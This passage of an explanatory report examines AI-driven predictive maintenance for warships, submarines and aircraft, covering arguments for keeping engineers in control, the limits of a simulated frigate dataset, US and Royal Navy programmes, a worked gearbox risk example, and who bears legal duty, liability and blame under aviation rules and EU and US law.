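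Fixed sensors would prevent this, but they produce far more data than a warship can easily send ashore. Navy officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had gone from one sensor reading an hour to one a second, a 3,600-fold increase. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) reports that limited ship-to-shore bandwidth was already holding back analysis.

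### The case for keeping engineers in control

In *The future of condition based monitoring*, Oldfield, McMonies and Haig (2022) argue that navies should be slow to hand maintenance decisions to AI. McMonies was with the Royal Navy, and the paper deals mainly with its nuclear submarines. These are few and cramped, so many systems have no backup. The Vanguard class is also staying in service beyond its design life, and sudden failures are becoming more frequent.

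The argument starts from three limits on any component:

- The **physical limit** is the point at which it breaks.
- The **regulatory limit** is much more cautious. Regulators and designers calculate it from the physical limit by applying a safety factor.
- The **engineering limit** usually lies between the two. It is how far an experienced engineer knows the component can go while any damage remains tolerable.

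Suppose a submarine's gearbox breaks at 200% of its rated load, the rules allow 100%, and engineers know that it can stand 130% for ten minutes. If the submarine is flooding and needs power to reach the surface, the chief engineer should run the gearbox at 130%. Software that limited it to 100% would protect the gearbox but could cause the loss of the submarine. Oldfield and colleagues add that a crew may even have to put saving the submarine ahead of reactor safety.

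They also think that software lacks the context to make such choices. Submarine engineers know their machinery so well that they can feel when something is wrong. They can also reason about causes and notice when the usual assumptions no longer hold, while software finds patterns in data.

Oldfield and colleagues illustrate the gap between research and service with a neural network that Jing and colleagues built in 2017 to diagnose gearbox faults. The network was trained on data from a gearbox studied in isolation. In a submarine, the vibration also depends on the rest of the drive train, the oil, and the temperature and humidity of the compartment. A network trained without these influences could become unreliable without anyone noticing. Measurement errors may also vary with the surroundings instead of averaging out. Oldfield and colleagues cite a 2013 study suggesting that even a small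 error can leave condition-based maintenance no better than maintenance at fixed intervals.

They conclude that developers should work with the engineers who will use the tools and test them in real operating conditions. Engineers should be able to understand each recommendation and override it. Requirements can be looser for wind farms, which have many turbines and few people nearby, so occasional mistakes are acceptable if maintenance improves overall.

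### How well the aircraft examples fit

The paper's two main examples come from flight control. In 2009, ice crystals caused the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 to give false readings, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer, then displayed faulty instructions. The crew followed them into a climb and never realised that the aircraft had stalled. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed, killing nearly 350 people, after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down to prevent a stall.

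Neither accident is good evidence for the argument about limits. On Flight 447, the pilots had control but were confused about what the aircraft was doing. Oldfield and colleagues call MCAS AI, but it followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. It did take control from pilots, but it was reacting to a stall that wasn't happening, not keeping them within a cautious limit that they had good reason to exceed.

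Maintenance forecasts also have less direct power. They can't physically stop an engineer from running a gearbox, and there is usually time to check them. Oldfield and colleagues concede that errors in controlling a machine are generally more dangerous than errors in maintaining it, though they think the weak points in how people and software interact are the same. They also accept that accurate monitoring could bring large benefits and that engineers' competence varies.

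Oldfield and colleagues don't measure how well submarine engineers judge remaining life. An engineer may feel that a gearbox is running roughly today without knowing whether it will last 60 days. Nowlan and Heap doubted that people could usually make that kind of judgement even by examining a used part. Oldfield and colleagues may also hope for too much from explanations, which did little to help people spot wrong advice in most of the experiments described earlier.

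Much of the argument holds despite these objections. A life predictor can go wrong because of a faulty sensor just as easily as MCAS did. Boeing didn't tell pilots that MCAS existed until after the first crash, and a ship's crew likewise needs to know what a predictor does and doesn't monitor. The point about context holds even without the comparison to aircraft. If a submarine struck the seabed yesterday, its engineers will suspect the gearbox, but a predictor can account for the impact only if a sensor or a person recorded it.

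Engineers can also lose control when crews shrink, because a right to override the software is of little use if nobody aboard has the time or skill to inspect the gearbox. Automated monitoring lets the Royal Navy sail with smaller crews, so fewer technicians are in the machinery spaces to notice a defect. US military policy ties personnel numbers to maintenance hours. Officials told GAO that early savings in maintenance hours from prediction could therefore lead to posts being cut too soon, and the services have taken temporary steps to prevent this.

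Overrides are risky too. Oldfield and colleagues also discuss the Challenger space shuttle, whose managers held the required pre-launch meetings but let the politics of a delay influence their decision. A captain under pressure to sail could misuse an engineer's discretion in the same way.

### The simulated frigate

Oldfield and colleagues also criticize a well-known study of ship propulsion. In *Condition-based maintenance of naval propulsion systems*, Cipollini, Oneto and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate wear with few direct measurements, because measuring it on a real ship requires a dry dock and experts. Navy confidentiality kept them from using real records, so they used a simulator that had been checked against real data. The simulated frigate sails in calm water, and its sensor readings contain no errors.

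Cipollini and colleagues' *Condition Based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Plants Data Set* contains 455,109 records and no missing values. The 25 readings in each record include outside air pressure but not outside temperature or the state of the sea. The quantities to predict measure present wear, not remaining life.

Therrio (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Development of a Condition-Based Maintenance Program*, trained a model on data from this simulator and got errors below 0.5%. This result is more impressive for the hull than for the turbine. The hull's wear measure ranges from 1 to 1.2, so always predicting the middle value would give an error of about 5%. The turbine's wear measure only ranges from 1 down to 0.975, so always predicting 0.9875 would give an average error of about 0.7%. Therrio, a US Navy lieutenant, notes that nobody knows the true wear of a ship's gas turbine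 until the engine comes off the ship.

Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues were still using the simulated frigate in 2026. In *Explainable Predictive Condition-based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Systems using Fuzzy Logic*, they classified compressors as decayed or sound with 99.24% accuracy, while an older, simpler method scored 99.37%. The data covers every combination of 51 compressor states, 26 turbine states and nine speeds. They split it at random within each class, so nearly every test case closely resembles cases in the training data.

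They also produced if-then rules to explain each result, the kind of help Oldfield and colleagues want. In their example, at the same throttle setting, air left the sound compressor at 577.6°C and the decayed one at 582.7°C. On a real ship, sailing from cold water into a hot climate could easily warm the incoming air by more than that difference. Two of the rules for a sound compressor are also worded identically (low temperature, medium shaft speed) but have confidence values of 0.77 and 0.56, so an engineer couldn't tell from the wording which to believe.

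### What the US Navy does now

The US Navy has used computers to assess the condition of ships' machinery since the 1990s, and in 2019 it began installing a newer system called Enterprise Remote Monitoring. *NSWCPD Engineers Spearheading Condition Based Maintenance (CBM) Program for U.S. Navy* (Ell, 2023) describes how the system's onboard models, known as digital twins, learn from past data what readings healthy machinery should give. If the actual readings differ, the system can add a recommended task directly to the crew's maintenance schedule. The navy also stores the data ashore, where engineers can compare ships. Analysing the data on board makes sense for a ship with a poor data link. However, detecting an abnormal reading doesn't show how long the machine will last.

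The destroyer USS Fitzgerald deployed with Version 4 in 2024. TWZ's *Destroyer Has Become First U.S. Navy Ship To Deploy Artificial Intelligence System* reported that it assessed about 10,000 readings a second. The system warned of a failing part early enough for the crew to order a replacement and collect it at the pier. This account comes from Zac Staples, whose company, Fathom5, built the system. He declined to name the part, and one success doesn't show how many failures the system missed.

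Senior maintenance staff on the ship check every recommendation, and developers use their feedback in updates four times a year. Frequent updates correct mistakes quickly, but each version is in service for only about three months before the next replaces it. Staples expected installations on a dozen or more ships a year from 2026.

GAO's 2022 audit found much slower progress across the armed forces. The Pentagon had issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, but 20 years later no service regularly replaced parts because of a forecast. In the navy's first shipboard trial, on the destroyer USS Mason, some algorithms were wrong and the crew ignored the prompts. In a second trial, the crew acted on more of the prompts. The navy had corrected the algorithms and also coached the crew, so the trial can't show which change made the difference. It also can't show whether the extra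 work prevented any failures.

Submarines were further behind, and their only projects were to gather and analyse data. Navy rules also allow exclusions for nuclear propulsion. Military Embedded Systems' *U.S. Navy pushing predictive maintenance, data analytics to improve fleet readiness* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the commander of the submarine force was still looking at how predictive tools could extend service life. He had 17 submarines in depot maintenance, and the target was 10.

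In one reported success, the Navy and Marine Corps estimated that replacing faulty parts early on H-1 helicopters had avoided 29 emergency landings. But most services had no specific way to measure the results of prediction. The Navy did have a measure for its destroyers, with a goal of cutting unplanned repairs to 38% of maintenance. Needless work can help meet that goal. If 50 of 100 jobs are unplanned, adding 32 unnecessary replacements lowers the share to 38% without preventing any failures.

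GAO made 16 recommendations and, in January 2026, listed nine as closed and seven as open. The navy had met all four that concerned its own ships and aircraft by naming a responsible body, publishing plans and setting up annual reporting. Most of the open ones are for the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps to measure results. The closed recommendations show that the navy now has a way to measure whether prediction works, but they don't show the results.

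The usefulness of forecasts also depends on the supply of parts. The US surface fleet uses machine learning to sort sailors' notes on why they missed maintenance. DVIDS's *The evolution of Surface Fleet maintenance management* describes one case in which delays that had looked like separate problems on different ships came from a wider shortage of parts. Predicting failures earlier wouldn't have helped much unless the fleet could also get the parts.

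### Royal Navy programmes

The Royal Navy's most visible recent work on prediction is for aircraft. In February 2026, it launched Version 3 of Motherlode, which gives squadron engineers predictive analytics and plain-language explanations of aircraft data (Royal Navy, 2026). BINDT's *Royal Navy expands AI scope* (2026) reported in May that the platform was expanding from helicopters to fixed-wing aircraft. Aircraft return to a base or ship after each flight, so engineers can check a prediction much sooner than they could on a submarine. Success with Motherlode would therefore be weak evidence that the navy could rely on predictions for a submarine's gearbox.

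For ships and submarines, the largest announced programme is a 15-year, £1.85 billion contract with Thales to support sensors. DE&S, the defence ministry's procurement organisation, says the contract will include predictive maintenance. The Maritime Executive's *Royal Navy Spends Big on AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance* (2024) reports that the targets at the start of the contract were to cut the average repair time by 100 days and the wait for spares by 44 days, and to improve reliability by 10%.

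### A 30-day forecast and a 60-day patrol

Suppose a submarine is about to leave on a 60-day patrol when an AI system predicts that its main gearbox has 30 days of useful life left. The crew can't replace the gearbox at sea, and if it failed, the submarine would have little or no propulsion.

The chief engineer first needs to know what "30 days" means. Suppose it is the mean running time before failure at normal load, with a standard deviation of 10 days. If the gearbox is damaged, it has a 99.9% chance of failing during the patrol. Shortening the patrol to 30 days would still leave a 50% chance of failure. Limiting the chance of failure to 1% would allow less than seven days at sea, including the journey home.

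Running at a lower load would help, but not enough. If damage grows with the fourth power of load, as in the crack example earlier, reducing the load by 20% raises the mean life to 73 days and the standard deviation to 24 days, which leaves a 29% chance of failure within 60 days. Each day back at normal load would use as much life as 2.4 days at the reduced load.

The alert may also be false. Suppose such alerts are right half the time, although with so few submarines this figure would be little better than a guess. A check finds 90% of damaged gearboxes and clears 95% of sound ones, and repeated checks make independent errors. Ignoring other causes of failure, the choices compare as follows:

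| Choice | Chance of failure if the gearbox is damaged | Chance of failure, allowing for false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Sail for 60 days | 99.9% | 50% |
| Sail for 30 days | 50% | 25% |
| Sail for 60 days at 20% lower load | 29% | 15% |
| Sail for 60 days after one clear check | 99.9% | 9.5% |
| Sail for 60 days after two clear checks | 99.9% | 1.1% |

In peacetime, the submarine should stay in port until maintainers have checked the gearbox in at least two different ways, such as an oil analysis and an internal inspection. Two oil samples could both miss a crack that sheds little metal, as the detectors on LN-OJF did. If either check finds damage, the navy should repair the gearbox or send another submarine. If such alerts are right 80% of the time, a risk of about 4% remains even after two clear checks, so the navy would need a third check to meet a 1% limit.

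Sailing and turning back if the vibration gets worse works only if the gearbox will then last longer than the journey home. If the patrol area is 12 days away and the gearbox fails five days after the warning, the submarine won't get back in time. Help from shore may not be available either. U.S. Fleet Forces Command describes kits that let maintainers on ships show a fault to a distant expert by video, but a submarine trying to stay hidden can't rely on a live link. The crew therefore needs written limits, test equipment and instructions before leaving.

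A commander may still have a strong reason to sail, such as an urgent mission and no other submarine to send. The engineers should state the risk of each option and what the crew could do if propulsion failed, and the commander should decide whether the mission justifies the risk. The engineers shouldn't lower their risk estimate because the mission is important. The navy should set its limit before such a case arises, especially since much civil safety law exempts military equipment.

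In an emergency at sea, however, the crew may have no time for checks. If the submarine is flooding and needs full power to reach the surface, the engineer should run the damaged gearbox as hard as necessary, and the predictor should not be able to reduce the power.

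## Settling who is responsible for a maintenance decision

When a gearbox fails after a wrong forecast, responsibility can mean legal duty, liability or moral blame. A legal duty to keep the machine safe exists before anything goes wrong, and a regulator can enforce it even if nobody is hurt. Liability determines who pays for the damage. Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could have done.

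Duty, liability and blame can fall on different people. Suppose an airline hires a competent company to monitor its engines, and one of the company's analysts deletes an alert to finish a shift early. The engine then fails and injures a passenger. The airline had the duty to keep the aircraft airworthy, the airline and perhaps the monitoring company must pay, and the analyst deserves most of the blame.

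### What aviation rules settle

The US rules for airlines, in the eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, make each airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft, even if it pays someone else to maintain them. For scheduled or safety-critical work, the airline must also be "directly in charge" of the contractor, which means its representative must be available to make decisions but doesn't have to watch the work. The FAA applies the same principle to contracted monitoring, so an airline can't escape its duty by showing that a vendor's software rated a bearing healthy.

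European rules are similar. EASA's *Annex I (Part-M)* calls the operator "ultimately responsible" and makes anyone who performs maintenance responsible for the tasks they do. Airlines in the same group can share an organisation that manages airworthiness. That organisation becomes responsible for carrying out the management tasks, but each airline remains ultimately responsible for its own aircraft. A supplier that only sends forecasts may not be performing maintenance, in which case it has no direct duty under these rules.

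The certifying engineer's duty is narrower. Under the UK CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*, the engineer signs to confirm that the ordered work was done properly and that no known non-compliance endangers flight safety. The US rule for charter and commuter operators, reproduced by J. J. Keller, also refers to known conditions. EASA holds certifying staff fully responsible for the maintenance and postponed items that their release covers.

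A US rule requires an airline's manual to prevent anyone outside the inspection department's chain of command from overruling an inspector on a required inspection, so a planner who is short of aircraft can't reverse the inspector's decision. The rule doesn't cover an engineer's decision about a predictor's alert, so the airline has to write that protection itself.

### What the rules leave unclear

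The word "known" is hard to apply when the evidence is a probability. The UK CAA's *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance* gives examples of dangers to flight safety, including significant cracks, fluid leaks and signs of burning, which are all conditions that already exist. A 4% chance that a bearing will fail before its next check isn't among the examples, and two careful engineers could disagree about whether it is a known danger. The probability limit described earlier would settle such cases if the operator's manual applied it to releases.

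An engineer who signs that they know of no fault may be telling the truth even when the green label is wrong and the bearing is about to fail. An engineer who doubts the label can ask for an inspection if the airline still has the tools and skills to do one. But if the forecast has replaced the inspection, the engineer may have nothing to check the forecast against. The FAA requires a certificate for judging airworthiness from monitoring data, but the certificate doesn't show that its holder can tell when a neural network is wrong.

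In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests that regulators ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but doesn't offer an answer.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued for two decades about who is responsible when a learning machine causes harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that learns can change its own rules during use, so its makers and users lose some of that control. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm it causes. He thought society would have to accept this or give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

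The argument only partly fits life predictors. Most of the predictors described here stop learning before they enter service, and engineers can test each version. However, nobody can list in advance every set of readings that will mislead a network.

Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because people choose how to design the technology and how to assign responsibility for it. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our existing practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to handle these cases. For example, someone can owe an explanation without deserving punishment.

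Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci accept that AI can leave gaps in responsibility, and distinguish four of them in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). People may be unable to find anyone culpable, get an explanation from those involved, or hold public bodies to account, and they may not recognise their own duty to prevent harm. An operator can do most about the last gap, by naming the person who must watch for the predictor's errors.

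The disagreement is mainly about whether people who choose to rely on a machine are responsible for individual errors they couldn't foresee. In aviation they usually should be, because someone has to accept the risk before a predictor replaces an inspection. If the operator accepted a 0.1% chance of failure on good evidence and a bearing then failed, perhaps nobody is to blame. But the same could be true of an inspection that misses one crack in 1,000, so AI didn't create this problem.

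### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares people who work with automation to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She worries that the person nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

Her cases include Air France Flight 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested it had closed. A certifying engineer who is shown a green label that is wrong could be in much the same position.

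A few well-known accidents can't show how often this happens, and the person nearest to a failure is sometimes at fault. But *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2020) gives some experimental support, finding that people reading about hypothetical crashes blamed the human more. Injured passengers usually sue companies rather than engineers, so the company tends to pay, while an engineer is more likely to lose a licence, a job or a reputation.

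### One engineer, two decisions

Suppose an airline has replaced a bearing inspection with a predictor and won't release an aircraft if the chance of failure before the next check is above 0.1%.

**The engineer follows a wrong "healthy" forecast.** The screen is green and shows a 0.02% chance of failure. The engineer has no contrary evidence and releases the aircraft. The bearing fails during the climb, and a passenger is injured. Investigators find that the supplier's latest update misread a new type of sensor, and that neither the supplier nor the airline had compared the update with the old version.

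Elish's warning fits this case better than Matthias's gap, because the engineer's name is on the release but the engineer had no practical way to check the forecast. Nobody foresaw the error, but a comparison would probably have exposed it, so the supplier and the airline had enough control to share the blame. There would be a real gap only if all of them had done every reasonable test. The engineer would deserve some of the blame if they had seen metal in the oil and ignored it.

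**The engineer overrides a correct warning.** This time the screen is red and shows a 4% chance of failure. The last nine alerts of this kind were false, so the engineer releases the aircraft. The bearing fails and the passenger suffers the same injury.

This case has no responsibility gap, because a person who had seen the warning made the decision. How much blame the engineer deserves depends on the checks. Suppose the bearing has a 4% chance of being damaged, and every damaged bearing fails before the next check. An oil test finds 90% of damaged bearings and clears 95% of sound ones. One clear test lowers the chance of failure to 0.44%, still more than four times the limit. Two clear tests with independent errors lower it to 0.05%, which is within the limit.

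An engineer who overrode the alert after fewer than two tests broke the airline's rule. Overriding it after two clear tests was reasonable. About one in 2,200 such releases would still end in failure, and investigators would see that one but not the releases that ended safely. The airline shares the blame if it knew about the false alerts for months or left the engineer no time to test.

Outsiders may judge an engineer who follows a prediction differently from one who overrides it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors whose decisions had harmed a patient. Accepting an AI's recommendation of standard care reduced the doctor's risk of being held liable, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave no similar protection. If the same is true of maintenance, engineers have a reason to follow the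 predictor even when their own evidence is better.

### Who pays under EU law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Software, including AI, counts as a product whether it runs on the aircraft or in the cloud. An airline that develops a predictor for its own use can count as the manufacturer.

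The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Older predictors stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Unless product-safety law sets another test, a substantial modification must change the product in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create, change or increase a hazard. Routine retraining may not meet this test.

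Information is not a product under the directive. A vendor that runs the software itself and sends the airline only a written monthly opinion might therefore argue that the directive doesn't apply.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, a court must consider any failure to prevent it. A predictor that replaces a safety inspection has much the same purpose, unlike one that only helps to plan spare parts.

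Warnings in the manual don't make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. So a supplier would struggle to blame a busy engineer for trusting a green label. The supplier can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available, although countries may remove this defence. The defence would probably fail for the unseen fan fault, because the test described earlier revealed that weakness.

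**Disclosure and proof.** The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

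Someone else's mistake doesn't reduce the supplier's liability to the victim. Suppose a passenger loses €1 million, and the supplier is 30% at fault and the airline 70%. If the software was defective and helped cause the injury, the passenger can claim the full €1 million from the supplier, which can then try to recover €700,000 from the airline under national law. If the predictor instead gave a correct warning, the passenger would probably have a claim only against the airline. On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes airlines pay up to a set amount for injuries in accidents on board, even when they are not at fault.

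Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used for work. If a failure destroys a €10 million engine, costs the airline €500,000 in cancelled flights and leaves a passenger with €200,000 in medical bills and lost earnings, the directive covers only the passenger's €200,000. The airline has to rely on its contracts and insurance for the rest, so it should negotiate the supplier's liability before it buys the predictor.

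In late summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith counted three of the 27 EU member states that had finished writing the Product Liability Directive into national law, and five with no known public progress (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported on 1 December that Germany's new law would cover software and AI from 9 December. If a country is late in passing its law, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

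The Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were split in October over reviving it. Claims that an airline or supplier was careless therefore still depend mainly on national law.

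### The United States and military equipment

US product liability is mainly state law. Claimants can usually demand internal documents before trial, but they generally have no equivalent of the EU's presumption for complex technology. In many states, someone who alleges a bad design must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. For a predictor, the alternative might be an earlier version that detected the fault.

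US law is less settled on whether software is a product. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court treated a printed chart for landing approaches as a product, which could help someone suing over a misleading forecast. In some states, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. The supplier in the example above would owe 30% of the passenger's loss there, and the passenger would have to collect the rest from the airline.

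US law limits claims for business losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected product-liability claims over supertanker turbines that had damaged only themselves. A shipping company whose predictor misses such a failure may have to rely on its contract rather than product liability.

Military claims are harder. Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), US service members can't sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter's escape hatch, also protects contractors from state-law claims over a design if:

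- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment matched them;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A supplier that retrains a predictor every three months might struggle to show that the navy approved the version that failed. If the supplier does qualify for protection from liability, an injured sailor may have nobody to sue, whether or not the predictor uses machine learning. Military benefits may provide some compensation.

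The EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, but the product liability directive does not. A sailor in an EU navy could therefore claim for an injury, though not for damage to the ship, and secrecy might make the evidence hard to obtain. The directive doesn't bind the UK, but in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) the UK Supreme Court allowed claims over soldiers' equipment to go to trial, while accepting that combat decisions need some protection from liability.

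### Who answers for what

For a civil aircraft, responsibility divides roughly as follows:

| | Legal duty to keep the aircraft safe | Liability for damage | Fair grounds for blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | Often none directly, unless it holds an approval or performs maintenance | Injuries caused by defective software in the EU; less certain in the US; business losses under contract | It hid a weakness or released an untested update |
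| Design approval holder | Sets the conditions for using approved monitoring | Injuries caused by a defective aircraft or built-in monitoring | It accepted weak evidence or ignored reports of missed failures |
| Operator | Airworthiness, including contracted work | Usually the first to pay passengers | It dropped a check without good evidence or gave staff no time to test |
| Planner | Keeps to the approved programme and limits | The employer usually pays | They postponed work past a limit without permission |
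| Certifying engineer | Confirms the ordered work and the absence of known dangers | The employer usually pays | They ignored contrary evidence or skipped a check they could have made |

Applying the last column fairly requires knowing what each person saw. The system should save this automatically for green labels as well as alerts, because an engineer who accepts a green label has no reason to write anything down.

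Legal minimums for keeping maintenance records may be too short to cover later product claims. US airlines must keep most of the records that support an aircraft's release to service until someone repeats the work or other work supersedes it, or for one year. EU product claims can generally start up to ten years after the product went on the market, and a substantial modification restarts that period. Ten years is therefore a better minimum for keeping the forecast and the decision. The sensor readings take little space, since 14 sensors over 40 flights produce 560 numbers if the predictor uses one value per sensor per flight.

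The supplier and the operator should each hold a copy, because the directive's disclosure rules cover only the parties to a case, and national law governs access to other companies' records. The FAA also expects airlines to have a procedure to protect monitoring data from loss or manipulation after an accident, and requires them to let US accident investigators see data used to judge airworthiness.

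If the engineer in the second version had taken two oil samples, the record might read:

| Record | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.2, installed 3 March; working copy stored | Whether an update caused an error, by running the same version again |
| Data | Readings from the last 40 flights; two flights missing; last reading at 05:50 | Whether the predictor had sound inputs |
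| What was displayed | Red label; 4% chance of failure before the next check; limit 0.1% | What the engineer could have known |
| Decision | Alert overridden and aircraft released at 11:40, with the engineer's name and authority | Who decided, and whether they were allowed to |
| Reason | Two clear oil samples, with laboratory numbers; revised chance 0.05% | Whether the decision was reasonable at the time |
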